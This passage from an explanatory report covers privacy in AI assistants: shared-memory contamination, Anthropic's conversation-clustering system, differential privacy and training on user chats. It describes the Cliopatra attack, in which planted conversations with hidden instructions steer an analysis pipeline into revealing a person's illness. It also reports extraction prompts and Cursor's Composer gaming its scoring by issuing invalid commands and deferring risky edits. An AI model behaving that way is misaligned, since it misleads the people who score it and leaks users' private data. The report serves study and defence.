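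Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They measured it by giving an assistant the same task with and without an earlier user's session in the store. They used GPT-4o in two environments. The first, EHRAgent, writes code to query hospital databases and reuses stored questions and solutions. They tested it on two collections of patient records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The second, MURMUR, simulates a Slack workspace where the assistant can see everyone's full request history.

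The researchers wrote 34 habits that were reasonable for one user and wrong for another. Some changed the meaning of a term, as in B's case. Some changed how the assistant handled data, for example by rounding costs to whole numbers. Others changed a whole procedure, such as leaving out messages with links when counting a user's activity. The researchers also tested a defence in which a model rewrites each session before storage to remove local habits, or stores nothing if it cannot separate them from the rest.

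| Test data | What the users share | Contaminated results | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Past questions and solution code | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | Past questions and solution code | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well on conversation but poorly on code. For example, it removed a sentence about rounding but left the rounding command in the stored program, and the assistant copied it. Cleaning reduced contamination from data-handling habits from 67% to 7% on eICU, but only from 69% to 47% on MIMIC-III. Yang and colleagues attribute this to MIMIC-III's more complicated structure, which made the assistant rely more on old code. Contamination from habits that shaped a whole procedure was the hardest to remove, falling only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

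Many of the errors were invisible to the user. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers rather than missing ones. The figure was lower on MIMIC-III, at 59%, because the more complicated code often failed to run.

These rates show how often a bad habit spreads under conditions that favor it. Yang and colleagues chose habits that would cause errors, paired them with related questions, and used only questions that the assistant otherwise answered correctly. The rates therefore do not mean that a shared assistant gets most questions wrong.

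GPT-4o is also an old model, from 2024. A newer one might ask C which definition to use, notice that B's applied to a single question, or be better at picking up habits from the store. But even a better model would have to guess whose rule something was, or when it applied, if the store did not record it.

More recent evidence suggests that the guessing is still unreliable. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of assistants that serve several users in an organisation. The test labels each piece of information by whether it is appropriate for the task and by which users may have it, so researchers can check for leaks in the assistant's answers, in messages between AI agents, and in shared memory. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even state-of-the-art models could not reliably filter out inappropriate information or restrict information to the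 users allowed to have it.

PiSAs concerns disclosure and Yang and colleagues measured errors, but both occur by the same route. If the analyst and the personnel officer at Marlow shared an assistant, the officer might ask for a sensible start date for the new contracts and get 15 March because the assistant had a stored note about the loan. The answer would be helpful, but it would also connect two of the clues to the merger.

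Johnson and colleagues' system is meant to prevent this by labeling each note private or public and filtering out private notes for other users. A model assigns the labels, treating deadlines and announcements as public and health or money as private. It chose correctly 96.0% of the time on a test set of 672 invented interactions. But it labels each note separately, and two notes that are each correctly labeled public can still reveal a secret together, like the two remarks about Ben's vote.

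### Colleagues, strangers and bystanders

How far information travels depends on who can read the stored memory and who receives the replies. In ordinary use, account memory does not pass facts from one stranger's account to another's. Meta (2026), for example, gives each Muse its own cloud computer, which no one else's agent can reach. The hints that Huang and colleagues measured leave the account only in replies that the assistant sends for the user. Those replies may reach a stranger at a hotel, but the hints don't appear in other users' sessions.

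Contamination through shared memory usually stays within a team or organisation, unless the organisation offers the assistant to the public. Johnson and colleagues included customer support and travel planning in their tests, and every user of their system can retrieve notes labelled public. The users of a shop's support assistant are strangers to one another, so a private note wrongly labelled public could show one customer's details to the rest.

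One account can also involve more than one person. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. It identifies five ways this happens and five areas of risk. A basic cause is that the standard chat format has a single "user" role for all human input. An assistant may therefore treat another person's words as the account holder's, or show stored information to whoever is typing.

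The review cannot show how common such problems are, because it included only studies that identified a risk. But it weakens the assumption that an account is enough to link conversations to one person. If a couple share a login, the system's memory may combine her medication and his debts in a single profile that matches neither of them, and each may learn what the other typed.

Garimella found identifying information about someone other than the user in 5.8% of memories, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. Nadia's sister, manager and friend might each have a note about her in their accounts. Account memory keeps these notes apart. Combining them requires access to all three accounts, which the provider already has.

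## How companies analyse millions of conversations

To combine what Nadia's sister, manager and friend typed, a provider would first have to find their three conversations among many millions. Providers already have software that analyses conversations in bulk, but they built it to answer broader questions, such as what people use an assistant for, where it fails and who is abusing it. Anthropic has documented its system in the most detail, introducing it in 2024 as Clio and now calling it Anthropic Insights.

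### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the system turns a sample of conversations into a list of topics.

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information. Anthropic calls each attribute that it extracts this way a facet.
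2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as assistants do with stored memories.
3. A method called k-means sorts the lists into clusters. It starts with k points, assigns each list to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. There can be thousands of clusters.
4. The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
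5. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. It also has instructions to exclude private information.
6. A model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes clusters with unacceptable scores.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. They define private information broadly, to include anything that would identify a 15-person business or a 100-person village. They estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, which would be about $490 for a million.

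This process groups conversations by subject, regardless of who took part. The four questions from Marlow and Tarn would go into separate clusters on loans, employment contracts, legal reviews and hotels, each among many requests from unrelated people. Nobody browsing those clusters would notice a merger. But if an analyst used the first step to ask the model which company each user worked for, and dropped the privacy instructions and size limits, Marlow's two questions would appear together.

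### Misuse that no single conversation shows

Anthropic drops some of these protections in safety investigations that look for abuse. It switches off the size limits and the automated privacy review, and its staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results.

In one case, the system found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that a search for matching text would have missed several of these operations, which the system found because it groups conversations by meaning.

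Anthropic also used the system before the 2024 US elections. Claude identified conversations about American politics and voting, the system clustered them, and staff checked the clusters for problems. They reviewed some conversations by hand and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. The Brennan Center writer in Just Security worried that a government could use much the same technique to search for likely protesters. Anthropic was enforcing its own published rules, but the method would work for either purpose.

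The system can also reveal faults in a provider's other safeguards. Anthropic has automated classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where the scores didn't match the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This method assumes that Claude's scores are right. In a check of 200 conversations, the scores correlated well, but not perfectly, with human ratings (0.84).

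Clustering is a poor way to find rare events because one extreme case does not form a cluster. It would probably miss a lone person planning an attack, though it would reveal a clumsy spam operation.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft have published

OpenAI's method is less likely to expose private details because it assigns fixed labels instead of writing descriptions. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details, and five classifiers based on language models then labelled each message by attributes such as topic and purpose. No human read the messages. The researchers excluded deleted conversations, people who had opted out of training, and people who gave their age as under 18. They found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, and that only 1.9% concerned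 relationships and personal reflection.

OpenAI also linked records for some users. Chatterji and colleagues related the message labels to people's jobs and education, using publicly available data, in a data clean room, a restricted system that lets researchers analyse combined data but take away only totals. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used a user identifier to connect heavy users' survey answers with automated labels of their conversations. No human reviewed those conversations either, so a promise that nobody reads conversations does not rule out linking them to other data.

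OpenAI now regularly publishes such statistics under the name Signals. OpenAI (2026) says it withholds figures for small groups and adds noise under differential privacy, but its report on the method does not give the amount of noise. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only messages from individual plans, up to September 2026.

Microsoft's largest study, *It's About Time* by Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations with identifying details removed. According to GeekWire (2025), it excluded business and school accounts. In a post of the same title, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain that their system extracts only a summary of each conversation, from which they learn its topic and intent. Health was the leading topic on phones at every hour of the day.

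### Outside researchers and a privacy audit

The companies chose the questions in all of these studies. In a pilot reported in August 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams choose their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). The teams were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team's study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

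The teams never had access to raw conversations. They wrote questions for Claude to answer about each one and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the study on its own servers, reviewed every cluster by hand, and gave the teams the cluster descriptions and counts. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's clusters, and withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading clusters. By contract, Anthropic could object to a publication only on grounds of user privacy, safety, accuracy or its own confidential information.

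The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such work when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

Researchers who cannot read the conversations also have a harder time finding their own mistakes. If they ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will name something even when nothing did, and they cannot check its answer against the text. The WildChat dataset helped only partly, because its conversations are more often casual or creative than those people have with Claude.

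Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the audit that followed. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, and asked them to identify users. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from it. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

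The audit tested the data that Anthropic released to researchers against Anthropic's own list of harms. The list includes exposing a recognisable company's unannounced plans, so a cluster that gave away Marlow's merger would have failed. The audit did not cover Anthropic's internal use of the system, and the list does not count recovering a hidden number as a harm in itself. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", anyone can work out that the remaining conversation was "high".

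### Cliopatra

A stronger attacker could try to influence the clusters instead of only reading them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *Cliopatra*, tested this on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. (Kairouz works at Google and also helped design Urania, a rival system.)

The attacker is an outsider who wants to know what illness a particular person discussed with the assistant. The attacker knows the person's age and gender, at least one symptom, and a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models the system uses, can open accounts and hold conversations, and can read the published clusters. The attacker plants conversations that are likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. These conversations contain hidden instructions meant to make the system's models include the target's illness in the cluster's description.

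The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and attacked 100 of the invented ones, one at a time. They built the copy with four families of models. The attacker named a disease only when the published clusters revealed one.

| Models in the copy | Attacker named a disease | Correct when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
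| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

For comparison, a model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22% of cases. The attack's advantage is that it almost never named the wrong disease. The 65% result came from the copy that used Qwen, but Anthropic did not design its instructions for that model. The 17% result for Claude is a better guide to Anthropic's system, although that copy also used older models.

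The automated privacy review failed completely in these tests. When the attacker knew five symptoms, Annamalai and colleagues extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four families. The reviewing model flagged none of these clusters and gave more than half of them the top score. It judged each fact separately and missed what the facts revealed together, reasoning that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender are common details, and that the symptoms were generic.

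The attack was much less effective in larger pools of conversations. With Claude and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease of 26% of targets in a pool of 1,000, 8% in a pool of 10,000, and 2% in a pool of 100,000. The 2% represents two people, whose diseases the attacker still identified correctly.

### Anthropic's reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In the appendix to its pilot, Anthropic argues that planting conversations is possible but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to attack or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and pass automated and human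 review.

The Cliopatra researchers respond that filters cannot catch everything and that the Imperial audit does not rule out their attack. A dishonest researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn about a study in advance and plant conversations in time. They say Anthropic did not consider this, and cite the company's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors can run very large numbers of conversations. They also developed a stealthier version of the attack that produces harmless-looking descriptions, which a human reviewer might approve.

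Anthropic's published threat model covers planted conversations and dishonest researchers, but as separate attackers. A dishonest researcher who also planted conversations would know the question and perhaps the dates, which removes two of the obstacles.

Random sampling is harder to get around. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. An attack on a chosen person therefore looks impractical for now. Exposing any user at all would be easier, but Annamalai and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their results are more worrying as evidence about the automated safeguards, the part a provider can most easily scale up when it wants to share more data.

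### A limit that does not depend on a model's judgement

Nobody can predict how much a chain of language models will reveal. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much including or leaving out one person's record can change what a provider is likely to publish.

Let x be a set of conversations, and let x′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be a process, with some randomness in it, that turns conversations into a publication. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible publications,

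Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions, and can be zero. If ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no published result can be more than e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with someone's conversation as without it. An attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the conversation was in the data could become at most 62% sure.

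Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations in a small town were about fertility treatment. The count is 13 if it includes a conversation with Nadia's sister and 12 if it doesn't. Anyone who knew about the other 12 could use the exact count to work out whether she had one. The provider therefore adds a random whole number z to the count, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so small errors are more likely than large ones. With ε = 0.5, the error has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

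If the provider publishes 15, the noise was either 2 or 3. The probability is 9.0% for noise of 2 and 5.5% for noise of 3. Before rounding, the first is 1.65 times the second, the maximum ratio the definition allows. The published figure slightly favours the view that the sister's conversation was included, but it could easily have favoured the opposite view.

No later analysis of the noisy figure can weaken this guarantee, however capable the model that does it. But publishing more figures from the same conversations does weaken it. Under a rule called composition, the values of ε add up, so k releases at ε each can total up to kε. Ten releases at 0.5 can total 5, which raises the certainty an attacker could reach from 62% to 99.3%. If a provider published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average them and cut the typical error to 0.28, usually enough to tell 12 from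 13. Composition accounts for this aggregation directly, because the provider has to add each new figure's ε to a running total and stop publishing when the total reaches a set limit.

The same definition can apply to a model's training, where it limits how much one record can change the weights.

### How Urania uses it

In *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers applied this idea to the kind of analysis that Clio performs, changing each step that could reveal something about a single conversation.

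1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres, with noise in their positions.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
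5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

An instruction planted in a conversation can have little effect here. Even if it completely controls the model that reads that conversation, it can change at most five keyword choices, and the noise masks a change of that size. The guarantee also holds if the models miss private information, whereas Clio relies on them to identify it.

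Urania's privacy protection makes its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on public conversations, and measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found. The totals below add up the privacy loss from each step, including choosing keywords. The middle column ignores δ.

| Total ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
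| No noise | 100% | 91% |
| 17 | over 99.99% | 72% |
| 14 | over 99.99% | 46% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 8% |

Even the strictest setting gives a weak guarantee in the worst case, and it loses nearly all the topics, partly because the private clustering finds far fewer clusters (about 300 at the strictest setting and 3,700 at the loosest). The descriptions also become vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under AI applications and open-source technology. A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions still preferred Urania's in 62–70% of cases, but Liu and colleagues suspect people would notice the lost detail.

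A real attacker may achieve much less than the worst case. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with ε = 25, a very loose setting, and only 15–51% of the diseases it named were correct, compared with 58–100% at ε = 50. The noise made the system print diseases that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could not trust the answer. Other researchers are now trying to preserve more detail. As part of this work, *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods, including Urania.

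A large pool of conversations makes the trade-off between privacy and accuracy much easier, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The study kept the total ε for all its published statistics to 0.04, which would raise an attacker's certainty from 50% to only 51%. At that setting, a single count has a typical error of about 35, which is small for a cluster of several thousand.

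The analysis still produced more than 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the wording people used for different purposes.

The Gemini guarantee applies to each conversation separately rather than to all of a person's conversations together. If the sample included 50 of someone's conversations, the combined limit would be 50 × 0.04 = 2, and an attacker's certainty could rise from 50% to 88%. Liu and colleagues say that protecting all of a user's conversations at once is an open problem for Urania.

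### True facts about groups, and the raw conversations

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a publication reveals. It does not hide what many records show together, such as the bases on Strava's map. Suppose that 300 people in Alderbridge ask about redundancy pay in a week when about ten normally do. The published figure will still be close to 300 if its typical error is 2.8. A reader who knows that Marlow is the town's main employer could guess that the company is about to announce job cuts, even though every conversation has its full protection. A lender might then turn down applicants from the town, including people who have never used an AI assistant.

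Adding enough noise to hide this would make the figure useless, since the research is meant to find such patterns. Tamkin and colleagues list harm to groups as a remaining risk of Clio. Under Anthropic's threat model, such harm counts as a privacy harm only when a group is so small that membership exposes individuals. Anthropic leaves wider concerns to the approval process for each study. That seems reasonable for a finding that many users are job hunting, but less so for the same finding about a town with one large employer, where the group is big but the conclusion is specific.

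Differential privacy also does not stop the provider from reading the raw conversations. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the published summaries, not the risks of collecting the data in one place. In both Urania and Clio, a model first reads each conversation in the sample, and the originals stay in the log unless the provider deletes them. Preventing the provider from reading them requires different technology, such as protected hardware. Without it, a provider that wanted to know about Marlow and Tarn could run a different query on the same conversations, and no privacy budget would apply because the provider would not need to publish the answer.

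## Training on users' conversations

A provider can also use its logged conversations to change the model's weights. This is called cross-session learning when the data comes from many users' sessions.

### From a chat to a new model

The conversation in which Nadia's sister asked about fertility treatment could enter a new model in five steps.

1. Consent: software checks the setting on the sister's account. Most consumer services train on conversations unless the user has switched this off. Nadia has no account and therefore no setting.
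2. Filtering: software removes details such as names and phone numbers. It might remove Nadia's name but leave her town and the treatment.
3. Selection: the provider picks conversations that could improve the model, such as those where the user corrected or rated a reply. Human reviewers may read some of them and suggest better replies.
4. Training: in fine-tuning, software adjusts the weights to make a chosen reply more probable. For a conversation x and a reply y, it reduces −log p(y | x), where p is the probability the model assigns to y. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, each gets a score, and the software makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
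5. Release: the provider tests the new weights and loads them onto the machines that serve its users.

### What the developers' terms allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examines the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the policies users see when signing up, which gave them 28 documents. They labelled the contents by hand, mostly using categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each set of labels.

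The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details from chats before training. Important terms were often missing from the main policy, and OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents.

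Companies change these terms often. More recent versions and reports give this picture:

- OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, which covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It does not train on temporary chats.
- Google trains on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* of 19 May 2026. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.
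- Microsoft trains on the Copilot conversations of signed-in adults unless they opt out, which also covers past conversations. It excludes uploaded files and users in several countries, including Brazil and South Korea.
- Anthropic switched from asking permission to an opt-out in September 2025, as Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not, and leaves deleted ones out of future training.
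- Meta offered no opt-out outside Brazil and Europe in November 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024). It planned to start training on European users' conversations with its assistant in May 2025 unless they objected, Fortune (2025) reported.
- Amazon keeps conversations with its Alexa assistant to "provide, personalize, and improve" its services, according to Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use*. That wording is broad enough to include training.

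Rating a reply can override a user's choice to opt out of training. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the entire conversation. At Google, feedback can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up may not expect to also share the questions they asked about a debt that morning.

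OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, and Microsoft excludes people who sign in with an organisation's account. The questions from Marlow and Tarn would probably stay out of training if the four employees used company accounts, but could enter it if they used personal ones.

### Skills and habits

Most of what a model learns from conversations is general skill. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives colloquial phrases and local references as examples. A model that has learned from thousands of chats how people in Leeds talk reveals very little about any one person.

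Training can also spread habits that no user asked for. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on approval ratings can teach a model to flatter. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of flattering and frank replies, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the flattering ones and 50% of the frank ones. The average is 55%. Reinforcement learning rewards replies for beating the average, so it favors the flattering replies, which are 5 points above it, over the frank ones, which are 5 points below. The difference is small, but over millions of ratings it keeps pushing the model toward flattery.

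In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The flattery reached even people who had never rated anything. This is also a kind of aggregation, since no single rating could have produced it, but it does not reveal anyone's private information.

### Memorised text

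Privacy is more directly at risk when a model memorises text, meaning that its weights retain a particular passage from the training data as well as general patterns. Extraction means getting that passage out. A common test gives the model the words c that came just before a passage s in the training data. The passage is extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation:

s = arg max f(s′ | c)

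Here s′ ranges over all passages of the same length, and f is the probability the model assigns to each. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) calls this verbatim memorisation and distinguishes it from associative memorisation, where a related fact, such as a person's name, is enough to retrieve another, such as their phone number.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found more memorisation in larger models and when training data was repeated. Another attack was to tell ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. After several hundred repetitions, the model began to produce other text, some of it from its training data.

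Those experiments mostly recovered text from the web. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested bots that developers had fine-tuned on conversations about bookings. These bots learn to summarise each conversation as a list of the user's requirements, such as a restaurant, a time and a phone number. The attack made a bot generate many of these lists, then ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data.

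When the attacker knew nothing about a booking, up to 67% of the individual details that the attack ranked highest were in the training data, and up to 26% of the complete lists of details were. When the attacker already knew part of a list, these figures rose to as much as 100% for individual details and over 70% for complete lists. These are best cases, and the attacker could see the probabilities behind the bot's words, which many services hide. A match may also reveal little, since a request for Italian food could have come from anyone.

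Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot recover the user's own messages from such a bot, because its training does not reward reproducing them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 reports from a German hospital. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, so patients' names appeared in the input but not in the text the models had to produce.

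The results were mixed. The researchers gave a small Llama model the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) before each name, plus the name's first letter. It completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, but each total covered only 15 different names. Without the first letter, it got one name right both before and after. For some larger models, the count fell after fine-tuning. The models had presumably never seen these private reports before fine-tuning, so the earlier scores show how often a model can guess a name.

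By a looser measure, which counted any name from the reports, fine-tuning a slightly larger Llama model raised the number of different names from 558 to 1,236. So information in the input can leak, but the stricter test suggests that a chosen patient's name is hard to recover.

### Later training can bring old text back

A model that passes a leak test may still leak private data after further training. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three models for the email addresses of employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after its collapse. They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on 1,052 factual questions, none of which contained an email address, and asked again.

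| Model | Addresses recovered before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The researchers had removed addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. They asked the models for 100 invented addresses, and the models produced none of them, so guessing does not explain the increase. The models' general knowledge scores and refusal rates changed little, so an ordinary check before release could easily miss the problem.

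The "after" figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, and the Enron emails have circulated publicly for two decades. A remark that one user typed once would probably be much harder to recover. But if the effect holds for conversations, a provider that trains a model on chats and finds no leaks could still expose some of those chats by later training the model on trivia.

Outsiders may be able to fine-tune a model themselves so that it reveals data from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracting pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training data. If a model's weights are public, attackers can also prompt it with the special markers used to lay out a chat. *Extracting alignment data in open models*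 (2025) shows that these markers can lead a model to reproduce data from the later stages of its training, because the markers first appeared there.

The Marlow–Tarn merger is much easier to find in the provider's log than through a model trained on the conversations. The model would have to retain rare details from four separate conversations and produce them together, probably without the email addresses that link them. Someone would also have to ask it the right question before 15 March.

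### Training every five hours

Slow training makes time-sensitive secrets less useful, because plans are old by the time a model trained on them comes out months later. But some companies now train much faster. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

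In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into scores. It adjusts the weights, tests the new version for faults, and releases it if the results are good. Speed matters because it keeps the scores based on the current model's behavior. In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

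Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. Cursor originally discarded examples where the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed its scoring. Fast training can help correct such habits quickly, but it can also release them to users quickly.

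A thumbs-up or thumbs-down score carries at most one bit of information, much less than the conversation it rates, so training on scores alone should preserve less private text than training a model to reproduce conversations. But the model's replies may contain details from a user's files, and training on scores can reinforce those details.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft that carries more than a score from users' conversations into training.

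1. A model reads records of its own past attempts one by one and writes down general lessons, adding each to the list so far.
2. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives these lessons in its context. The model being trained, the student, does not.
3. The student writes a response. Training adjusts its weights so that the probability it gives each successive token moves closer to the teacher's.
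4. The updated model goes back into use and produces new records.

The student learns to act as if it had read the lessons. For a response y to input x with lessons e, the training reduces the average over its tokens of

KL( student(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, earlier tokens) )

where KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second.

Dong and colleagues tested this on two simple puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In one, where the player pushes a box to a target, a small model succeeded 7.5% of the time. Putting the lessons in its context raised the success rate to 18.2%, and training them into its weights raised it to 21.4%. Training on the raw records instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 7.8%.

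This suggests that extracting lessons helps privacy as well as performance, because a rule about pushing boxes contains nothing about who played. But extraction also creates a readable document that combines material from many sessions. If lessons were carelessly extracted from business conversations, that document might include the fact that Marlow's staff are asking about contracts with different working hours, and training would then encode that in the model's weights.

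Other researchers offer continual learning as a service, running a similar process behind an ordinary chat interface. The service stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly, because nobody can rerun a real customer's request to get a second example.

Few organisations train this way yet. Denton (2026), in *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, described three stages: a single batch of past records, a daily batch, and training that runs continuously alongside the service. He said many businesses are still at the first. Gradient Flow, in *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, counts more than 20 startups working on some form of continual learning, but expects updates to memory and instructions to spread faster than updates to weights because they are easier to inspect and reverse.

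### One model for everyone or one each

The privacy risk depends heavily on who uses the updated weights. When a provider trains one model on everyone's conversations, a detail it memorises from one conversation could reach any user. A company could instead train a separate version for each customer, often by storing a small set of weight changes and loading it only for that customer's requests. Cursor is exploring separate versions for particular organisations.

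A personal version of the model, trained on one user's conversations, would work much like account memory. Strangers could not query it, but its owner could not read or correct what it had learned as easily as they could with a list of notes. A company version would be closer to shared memory, with the same risk of leaks between colleagues. But each version would learn only from its own users, and so lose the main advantage of training on everyone's conversations.

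### Learning from all the copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that attraction could be enormous. Copies of one model could work in every job in the economy at once and pool what they learned, whereas a person can learn only a few jobs in a lifetime and cannot copy that knowledge to someone else. Patel has argued that such a system might quickly become superintelligent without further breakthroughs in algorithms. Dong and colleagues make the milder argument that wider use of a model gives it more to learn from.

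The amount of experience is large. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent ten minutes a week with it, that would total 200 million hours a week, or about 2,500 working lives of 80,000 hours each.

Pooling also has a technical advantage when all the copies are the same model, because a model seems to learn best from lessons it produced itself. In the other game that Dong and colleagues tested, a small model's success rate rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after it learned from its own attempts, but only to 22.7% when the lessons came from a larger model.

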